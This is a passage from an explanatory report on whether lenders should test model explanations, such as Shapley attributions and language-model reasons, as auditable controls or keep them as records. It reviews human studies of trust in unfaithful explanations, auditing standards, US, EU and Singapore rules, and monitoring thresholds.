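| Results of fidelity tests, with those of the random control | Following fidelity over time |

If the lender had compared the two model versions in the second row, it would have found the outdated copy on the day of the update, without running a fidelity test. The seed matters most when the explainer takes few samples, because the ranking can change by chance. If Monday's explanation puts debt first and Tuesday's puts the late payment first, an engineer with the seeds can rerun both with more samples and see whether the rankings agree.

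When a model explains its output by stating reasons in text, the log should hold the full prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and the text itself. A supplier's model may not produce the same text twice, even with the same prompt, version and settings, so the stored text may be the only copy of what the officer read.

Capturing the basic data may take little computing power. Amazon's system saves each input and output to disk and uploads them separately from the live service, and Nigenda and colleagues measured changes of less than 1% in processor and memory use. Customers attach an identifier to each request so that the system can match the request with the true outcome when it arrives. The same identifier could link an explanation to its decision. But the system captures only the model's inputs and outputs, so the lender would have to add the explainer's settings and test results.

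The log can also help find the cause of a drift alert. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that statistical drift tests often give little information about causes, so a parsing error can look like a seasonal change. It describes a method that maps how the parts of a system affect one another and uses Shapley values to trace a change to its likely source. A lender can start more simply by rerunning last month's logged explanations with their recorded settings. If the results differ from those on file, the difference comes from a change in the software, not in the applicants.

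## How people respond to poor explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge an explanation's fidelity by looking at it, which suggests that a lender needs fidelity tests even if a loan officer reads every explanation. They don't test this claim in an experiment. Most experiments have instead tested whether people notice a wrong answer, which is slightly different, because an officer could overturn a bad refusal using the application alone and never notice that the explanation misdescribed the model.

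### Empty and scrambled explanations

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared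 with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The empty explanations, which are degenerate in the sense used here, seem to have worked about as well as the real ones, but the groups were too small to give reliable percentages and everyone in them had an IT background.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a larger study with 213 participants, found a similar effect on trust. Adding an explanation raised trust, with no significant difference between three formats.

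Data scientists can also overlook problems that an explanation reveals. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) had eleven data scientists examine income predictions based on census data, using either SHAP or a more readable model with its own charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predicted income jumped at that age. The charts showed the jump accurately, but only four participants questioned it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems.

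Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did and were about as willing to deploy the model, but they were less confident that the model itself was reasonable. Both groups saw the same model, so those with scrambled explanations had apparently noticed something odd and blamed the model instead of the explanations. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

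### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people who worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Across three datasets, the AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026) both found that a language model's explanation often persuades people even when the model's answer is wrong.

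Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but knew too little to check the answer. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. Because half of the answers were wrong, the table's figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

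| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They also made as many correct judgments as people who saw arguments for both sides. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about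 100 wrong answers, so differences of 5 or 6 points in the share they accepted could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments may still be the better choice for a lender that loses more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one.

These results did not require faithful explanations. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they did not describe how R1 reached its answers. Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers with a version that debated the answer rather than explaining the model. They rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although only these two versions were based on R1's own reasoning.

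### Finding the step that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, come closer to testing whether people can judge fidelity. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and let the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the original later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

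Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these experiments. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They also saw what the target sentence would change to. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only slightly more often, about 40% of the time. Neither education nor experience with AI made much difference.

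One question suggests why people did so badly. A model was calculating how far a runner sprints each week, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that states the distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model went on to plan its next step instead of stating the distance.

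The test is severe because it counts a different next sentence as a dependence even if the model would still have reached the same total. Participants may therefore have understood what supported the answer and failed only to predict the wording. A loan officer needs to know what changed the decision, which could be easier to see. But the officer would also lack the hint that Levy and colleagues gave participants, and the results give no reason to think that reading a chain of thought carefully is enough to identify which parts the model used.

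### Clinicians and a visibly biased model

Professional expertise may not be enough to overcome these difficulties. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states on written patient cases. The clinicians saw AI predictions with or without image-based explanations, and some predictions came from deliberately biased models. With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% above the baseline. With a biased model, it fell 11.3% below the baseline, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

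The explanations in this study were faithful to the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still did not recover the lost accuracy. A low-fidelity explanation that highlighted the lungs instead would presumably have been even harder to catch, because nothing in it would have looked wrong.

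Reviews of the medical literature are not much more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, also found that AI support with explanations had little effect on diagnostic performance. Participants found the support most useful when it agreed with their own reasoning, so they were unlikely to find it useful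 when it could have corrected them.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In earlier experiments, the explanations often didn't make checking easier, so people had no more reason to check than they would have had without them.

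Suppose one in 20 of a model's recommendations is wrong and each undetected mistake costs the lender £800. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of £40 per recommendation. Checking isn't worth doing if it takes an hour of an officer's time, at £50, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation cuts the work to 15 minutes, or £12.50.

An explanation that says "late payment in March, see page 12" could save the officer time, because they can turn to page 12 and see whether the payment was late. But nothing on that page shows whether the late payment caused the refusal. A model that refused the applicant because of their postcode and then cited a real late payment would pass the check. Faster checking helps the officer find mistakes about the applicant, and with them some wrong decisions, but it doesn't reveal low fidelity.

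An explanation can also expose a wrong answer by giving bad reasons for it. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. In tasks where both the readers and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved the readers towards the correct answer. Explanations expose mistakes best when they are faithful, because an explainer that replaced the model's bad reasons with good ones would hide the mistake.

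### Telling readers how faithful an explanation is

Some readers react to low-fidelity explanations even when nobody has warned them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), low-fidelity explanations lowered trust in a moderately accurate model, while high-fidelity ones did not. It is hard to know whether low fidelity itself caused the drop in trust, since low-fidelity explanations often look odd too. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

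Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated fidelity from plausibility by showing a fidelity score beside each explanation. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students chest X-rays with heatmaps that highlighted either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area. The score was the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation's simple formula and the model had about the same output, and it was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate and asked whether they would recommend it, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

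The table shows how much their average recommendation changed. It includes only doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly themselves and students who had got all four wrong.

| Comparison | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible instead of implausible heatmap, high score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Plausible instead of implausible heatmap, low score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low score, plausible heatmap | +0.82 | +0.32 |
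| High instead of low score, implausible heatmap | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two figures are statistically significant, and the second is the most worrying. A fidelity score of 0.05 means the heatmap shows almost nothing about the model, so it shouldn't matter whether it highlights the right part of the lung. Yet a plausible heatmap raised the doctors' recommendations by more than a point. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps were more important than "any F value stats", meaning the fidelity scores.

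Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on fidelity and experts on plausibility. The evidence about experts is fairly strong for such a small study. The evidence about laypeople is weaker, since the students' figures are all close to zero. It comes mainly from a butterfly task in which the doctors were the laypeople, and one of the two comparisons there was significant.

Real scores would also be harder to use than 0.05 or 0.95. The linear formula fitted to our loan model matches five of the model's eight decisions, so it would score about 0.63. That score doesn't show which decisions the formula gets wrong, so a loan officer couldn't tell from it whether the formula is good enough for a particular applicant.

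General warnings may do no better. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), misleading explanations led most of the law students who saw them to trust a bail model they would otherwise have rejected, despite a clear warning about the explanations' limits.

### Testing reviewers with equally plausible explanations

These studies don't show how a loan officer would respond after reading thousands of explanations from the same system. Sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes in Eiband and colleagues' study, about 20 minutes in Palod and colleagues', and about an hour in Levy and colleagues'. With time, an officer could learn to recognise the system's usual faults, or could stop reading its explanations. Few participants were doing anything like their own jobs, except in the medical studies and Kaur and colleagues' study.

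Many studies also omit the relevant comparison. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it couldn't show whether explanations helped people reject bad advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* assigned 101 physicians to a control group or to one of three formats of advice, so it tested the format of explanations rather than their fidelity.

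*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct test. The researchers shuffled the features and contributions in explanations of recommended insulin doses, then gave the faulty versions to clinicians without telling them. But the test used only ten cases, and experts first made sure that none of the shuffled items matched a plausible clinical situation, so the clinicians saw only the kind of faulty explanation that is easiest to notice.

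To test whether people can detect low fidelity, researchers would have to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations that look equally sensible. The lender's outdated explainer could be used for this test, because its old values for our applicant look as reasonable as the correct ones. The lender could show the correct values to half of its officers and the outdated ones to the rest, and count how often each group questions the explanation. Using past applications would avoid putting live decisions at risk.

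If the two groups raised questions equally often, their review would not help detect this fault, however carefully they read. Without such a test, a lender has no good reason to treat an officer's acceptance of an explanation as evidence of its fidelity.

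## A failed control or a gap in the documents

If loan officers can't reliably recognise an unfaithful explanation, the lender has to decide whether to test its explanations some other way. That depends on who uses them. A wrong explanation in an archive does little harm until someone opens the file, but one that an officer or an applicant acts on can do harm the same day. Auditors have terms for this difference because they often have to judge whether a company's safeguards work or are only documented.

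### What auditors mean by a control

A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, with an owner, a test and a required response. For example, a company might require two signatures on every large payment to prevent some frauds, and compare its books with the bank's statement each month to detect errors. The best-known general framework, *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), comes from COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing bodies. It sets a standard of "reasonable assurance" that an organisation will meet its objectives, so a control doesn't have to be perfect.

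Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation. Under AS 2201, the standard for auditing the financial controls of US listed companies, a control has a design fault if it would miss its objective even if everyone carried it out as intended. It has an operating fault if the design is sound but the control doesn't work as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly.

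Our lender can have either fault. Suppose its denial notices list the two features with the largest Shapley values. Our applicant's values are 2 for debt (D) and 1.5 each for the late payment (L) and the short history (H). If the software breaks the tie in favour of L, the notice lists debt and the late payment. The explainer is working correctly, but clearing the debt would not bring approval, so this is a design fault if the notice is meant to tell applicants what to correct.

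The outdated explainer is an operating fault. The lender has changed its formula from s = 2D + 3(L and H) to s = D + 4(L and H), but the explainer still queries the old formula, so the notice still names debt.

The officer's review can fail for reasons unrelated to the explainer. The design was at fault at the vendor that Bhatt and colleagues described, where the explanation arrived after the officer had vetted the decision and so could not have prevented a bad refusal. A review can also fail in operation, because the officer has no power to override the model or has stopped reading the reasons.

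Strictly speaking, the control is the officer's review, and the explanation is the information that the review depends on. Auditors often see this arrangement. If a manager reviews a monthly list of overdue invoices and the software omits every invoice from one region, the review fails however carefully the manager reads, so auditors test the list as well as the manager's review. Treating an explanation "as a control" means testing it as auditors test the list.

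Documentation, by contrast, is meant to let someone reconstruct later what happened. It fails when a record is missing, wrong or impossible to find, and the lender fixes it by completing or correcting it. Documents are fairly weak evidence that a control works. AS 2201 ranks the ways of gathering such evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. An auditor who finds the values 2, 1.5 and 1.5 in our applicant's file learns that the lender produced an explanation, but has to run the explainer on the live model to learn that the values should have been 1, 2 and 2.

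The file with the wrong values may be a good record. If the officer saw 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the file should contain those numbers, because overwriting them with the correct ones would destroy the evidence of what the officer relied on.

### From reliance to testing

The argument for testing explanations as auditors test controls has four premises:

1. Someone relies on the explanation to catch errors or to justify decisions.
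2. The explanation serves this purpose only if it is faithful to the model.
3. Fidelity can fail while the explanation still looks normal.
4. The person reading it usually cannot tell.

If all four hold, reading the explanations won't reveal a failure. Someone has to test them while they are in use, and someone has to act when they fail.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that fidelity can fail without visible signs. Both the outdated copy and the selectors that encode the answer in their choice of words or pixels show how this can happen. Nobody knows how often it happens in live systems, so the size of the risk is unknown. The human studies only suggest that readers can't detect such failures, because none compared faithful and unfaithful explanations that look equally sensible.

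An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. A page reference can help an officer check a fact about the applicant even if the model did not use that fact, and for this purpose the lender should test whether the references are correct. The explanation must be faithful when the reader uses it to draw a conclusion about the model, for example that it refused the applicant because of the late payment, or that it did not use the postcode.

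The argument also assumes that nothing else would catch the failure in time and that a workable test exists at a reasonable cost. The list leaves out both assumptions.

Rerunning a sample of explanations every month need not take much computation. If each explanation takes 200 model calls, rerunning 20 takes 4,000 calls, which is less than half a day's traffic for a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a day. A random sample of 20 refusals would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects half of all refusals, but it would have an 82% chance of missing one that affects 1% of them.

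### Objections

If nobody at a lender relies on the explanations, the argument doesn't apply and the lender can treat them as records. Bhatt and colleagues did find firms where explainability had become a formality. But the lender should test whether this is true of its own staff, for instance by withholding the explanations from half of its officers for a few weeks and comparing how often the two groups override the model.

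People can also start relying on explanations without anyone deciding to allow it. Suppose engineers store attributions for debugging, and a compliance team later starts drafting denial notices from them. Applicants will then act on numbers that nobody checked for this purpose, even if no loan officer has read them.

An outdated explainer makes a lender's denial notices wrong without changing any decision, so the lender can't detect the problem by monitoring its results. This answers another objection, that the reasons hardly matter if the lender already monitors results and its decisions are good. Monitoring results is enough for some other uses. An engineer who repairs a model after reading an explanation soon finds out whether accuracy has improved, so a misleading explanation wastes only the time spent on the repair.

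Repeat applications would be a better result to watch. If applicants clear the debt named in their notices and the lender refuses them again, something is wrong with the notices. But this evidence takes months to arrive and comes only from people who followed the bad advice.

The lack of an agreed measure of fidelity seems a more serious obstacle, since a control needs a test. The choice of measure matters. The table uses the live formula, s = D + 4(L and H), to compare the notice from the outdated explainer with the correct one.

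| Reasons in the notice | Drop in score when both are removed (comprehensiveness, higher is better) | Drop in score when only these are kept (sufficiency loss, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and late payment (outdated) | 5 | 4 |
| Late payment and short history (correct) | 4 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness rates the wrong notice higher. A lender that had chosen this metric could run the test every month, record excellent results and never discover that its notices were wrong. Auditors would call this a design fault in the test.

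However, the lender can find this particular failure without a fidelity measure, by rerunning the explainer on the live model and comparing the reasons with those in the notices. Auditors use the same method when they perform a control again. Rerunning the explainer detects faults in operation, but it can't show that listing the two largest Shapley values was a sensible rule. To show that, the lender needs a fidelity test suited to denial notices, such as replacing one named factor at a time and checking whether the decision changes. The disagreement about measures therefore makes an explanation's design hard to verify, but hinders checks on its operation much less.

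In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can understand directly. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places, and readers can't know where. She also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her examples include a short list of rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS score used in US courts.

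Her argument is strong for lenders, whose data are mostly of this kind. Our lender's formula is a single line that an officer could read beside the score, so it hardly needs an explainer. If the software printed the formula that produced the score, the reasons could not come from an old copy.

Two difficulties remain even then. The lender has to make sure that the printed formula is the one in use, which it can do by comparing version numbers. It also has to turn the formula into reasons for a denial notice. The formula shows that "L and H" adds 4 points, but the lender still needs a rule for reporting two factors that count only together. Rudin's remedy is not available where no readable model can do the job, as when a lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters.

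### When a record is enough

A lender can treat an explanation as documentation when nobody acts on it directly, or when a mistake would be noticed anyway and would be easy to correct. A chart of average attributions in an annual report to the board is a typical case. The board may want to know which features the model uses most, but it doesn't use the chart to approve or refuse anyone. Other examples are an engineer's working notes and a readable model whose formula the lender stores with each decision.

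Explanations kept in case of a later dispute can also be records, provided the lender can regenerate them. If an applicant challenges a refusal after a year, the lender can rerun the explainer on the model that made the decision and correct any error before anyone relies on the explanation. If the lender has not kept everything it needs for the rerun, the stored explanation is the only account of the decision, and nobody can check it.

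Treating every explanation as a control would mean giving each one an owner, regular tests and someone ready to respond. A small team that investigated every odd attribution in the engineers' notes would have less time to check the reasons sent to applicants.

The same attributions can require both treatments. Our applicant's go into the audit file, where they need only be complete and retrievable. But the lender also uses them to write the denial notice, so the process that generates them needs testing. Skipping that testing because they were first stored as a record would be a mistake.

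### A month of wrong denial notices

Suppose the lender switches to the new formula on 1 March and the explainer keeps querying the old one. In March the lender receives 4,000 applications and refuses 1,000. Of the people refused, 500 have high debt. Their notices name debt and a late payment, but the correct reasons are a late payment and a short history. The other 500 have no debt, and their notices are correct because both formulas give the same two reasons.

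| | Treated as documentation | Treated as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An applicant complains, or a file review happens to compare model versions | A scheduled rerun of a sample on the live model gives different reasons |
| Owner | Whoever keeps the records | A named person who can stop the notices |
| Past decisions reopened | The complainant's, or those in the reviewed files | Every refusal since the last test that the explainer passed |
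| Remedy | Correct the file and write to the complainant | Reconnect the explainer, send 500 corrected notices, and have officers look again at refusals they upheld after reading the wrong reasons |
| Proof of repair | The file is complete | New samples give matching reasons, including after the next model update |

An ordinary file review would probably miss the error, because the notice matches the explanation on file and both are dated and complete. The lender would most likely discover it when an applicant pays off the debt, applies again and is refused again. By then the lender may have sent thousands of wrong notices, and a team that treats the problem as one bad record has no obvious reason to look for the others.

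Deciding which cases to reopen also takes care when the fault is treated as a failed control. The additivity check, for example, passes for refused applicants with debt, because their old attributions still add up to the live score, and fails for those without debt. It therefore flags only the 500 notices whose reasons are right. A lender that reissued just the flagged notices would resend all the correct ones and leave every wrong one in place. It has to work out when the explainer stopped matching the live model and reopen every case since then.

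Repairing the explainer can also hide the design fault. Once the lender reconnects it, our applicant's values become 1, 2 and 2, and the notice names the late payment and the short history. Correcting either would bring approval, so the notices look fine. But the lender still lists the two largest values, so a notice could name debt again after another update. The owner should therefore check whether the rule suits the notice and whether the explainer is running on the right model.

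The lender could have avoided the incident by comparing model versions. This comparison is a control if the records team does it at every update and has to stop the notices when the versions differ, even if the lender calls it record-keeping.

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets requirements for the reasons a lender gives but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official commentary requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The 500 wrong notices fail the second requirement because they omit the short history, even though the debt they cite was a factor in the score. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted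 against the applicant, and no rule requires a fidelity test.

Besides informing applicants, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination. Congress expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this works only if the reasons are faithful, because otherwise a lender could cite something innocuous when the real basis was a protected characteristic. Using the notices to discourage discrimination is therefore reliance in the sense of the argument above, even if no loan officer ever looks at them.

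In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in circulars that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew those circulars in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. A 2026 final rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, but kept the notice requirements. Lenders therefore still have the same duty, but they no longer have an official interpretation of how it applies to algorithms.

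Regulation B also gives lenders a reason to keep a control. It excuses an inadvertent error in a notice, which is one the lender can show was unintentional and occurred despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. A lender with a monthly rerun on record could at least make this case for its March notices. A lender with only complete files would struggle to name such a procedure. It is an open question whether a court would accept an outdated explainer as an inadvertent error.

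US banking supervisors look at explanations mainly when a bank validates a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which distributed it to national banks with its own *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies mention "interpretability measures" as one way to judge whether a model is conceptually sound when its theory is hard to evaluate. For ongoing monitoring, they ask whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change, and our lender's model would pass that test throughout March.

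The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover reasons written by a language model, but the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for anything outside its scope. The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act on violations of law that result from poor management of model risk, which could include inaccurate denial notices.

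A bank could still bring its explainer under the guidance by counting it as a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling arguably fits this definition. The explainer would then have its own inventory entry, validation and monitoring, and "performing as expected" would have to mean its output was faithful. The agencies don't draw this conclusion themselves.

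In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues consider whether explanations can meet such guidance. They point out that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, as long as the bank manages the resulting risks with other safeguards. This is reasonable if the safeguards work without the explanations, as a limit on the size of automated loans would. But if the main safeguard is an officer who reads the model's explanations, the bank still relies on them.

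Singapore comes closer to treating explainability as a control. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They build on a review of banks' practices that MAS described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, institutions must control risk throughout a system's life in areas that include transparency and explainability, human oversight, and testing. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions have until 7 October 2028 to comply with the sections that contain these controls. Expectations about board oversight and AI inventories apply a year earlier. To help institutions, MAS published a toolkit in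 March 2026 with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) matches controls to risk. *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, in The Straits Times, reports that basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls. In the consultation version, MAS (2025) proposed that institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. The reliance rating is close to the distinction between a record and a check, but it covers the AI system as a whole. A bank could rely heavily on a model and not at all on its explanations, or the reverse.

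The Business Times reports that, under the guidelines, an institution should also consider restricting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI service if it cannot bring the risk within its own limits. A lender that uses a supplier's language model could have grounds to do so if the reasons the model gives are persistently unfaithful.

The European Union's AI Act covers explanations in three articles, and it classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 13 is mostly about documentation. It requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that include, where applicable, information to help users interpret the output. Article 14 treats explanations as part of a control. It requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly with the available interpretation tools, who stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and who can override it. An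 overseer who reads an outdated explanation cannot interpret the output correctly, so Article 14 seems to depend on faithful tools, although it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. An amending law postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably take practical effect for lenders on the same date.

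The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires European lenders that automate their decisions to explain them. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Even a clear explanation of a formula that the lender has retired would not meet that requirement.

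The Court added that giving people a complex formula is not enough, but that it could be sufficient to tell them how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This form of explanation would have protected our lender in March, when the explainer was querying the wrong model. The old and new formulas make the same decision for all eight possible applicants, so the statement "without the late payment, we would have approved your loan" would still have been true for our applicant.

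## Alarm thresholds and what happens when an explanation fails

A lender can check each explanation before anyone uses it, or it can monitor the whole stream of explanations. A check can stop a bad explanation from reaching the loan officer. A monitor usually raises an alarm only after people have read some bad explanations, but it can detect faults that don't show up in any single explanation.

Suppose the explainer draws only ten random orders for our applicant and by chance gives the late payment (L) 2.4 and the short history (H) 0.6, when both should get 1.5. The explainer's estimated sampling error would be large, so a check can stop this explanation. A monitor of average attributions would miss it, because such errors cancel out over many applicants. The outdated explainer's values for our applicant pass the sum check because they add up to the live score, but a monitor that recomputes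 a sample of explanations on the live model finds the fault.

| Failure | Check on each explanation | Monitor of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Detects it from the sampling error | Usually misses it |
| All attributions are zero | Detects it | Detects it by counting such cases |
| Every applicant gets the same reasons | Misses it, since each explanation looks normal | Detects it |
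| The explainer queries an old model | Detects it for some applicants | Detects it by rerunning a sample |
| A rare fault affects one kind of applicant | Detects it if the test suits the fault | Needs a large sample |

### Setting the threshold

Monitoring needs a threshold, a score below which someone has to act. A lender can set it using scores from a month when its explanations passed fidelity tests. If 2% of that month's explanations scored below 0.12, a threshold of 0.12 gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% for as long as the applicants stay similar. If the lender instead accepted the month's explanations only because nobody complained, an outdated explainer's scores could become the standard.

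Scoring random explanations shows whether the threshold is high enough. If 95% of them score below 0.08, a threshold of 0.12 rejects nearly all of them. When real and random explanations get similar scores, no threshold separates them well. In the ERASER results for FEVER, explanations based on attention weights scored barely better than random ones, so a threshold that rejected most of the random explanations would probably reject most of the real ones too.

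The threshold also depends on what each kind of error costs. If a review costs c and a bad explanation that gets through costs m, a review is worthwhile when

P(the explanation is bad, given its score) > c / m

A 15-minute review costs our lender £12.50. If a bad explanation costs £100, the lender should review any explanation with more than a 12.5% chance of being bad. This assumes that the review always finds and fixes the fault. A wrong debugging chart for an engineer costs less than a wrong denial notice, so the same explainer can need two thresholds.

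Conventional thresholds, such as Amazon's 0.90 for attribution drift, take none of this into account. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data in which nothing changed. One of the monitors was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share of the new data, p, with its share of the old data, q:

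PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Singh monitored inputs with the population stability index (PSI), using ten bins and the usual industry threshold of 0.2. PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. When nothing has changed, PSI with ten bins averages roughly 9/n for n cases a day. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, already close to the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. PSI would have the same problem with attributions.

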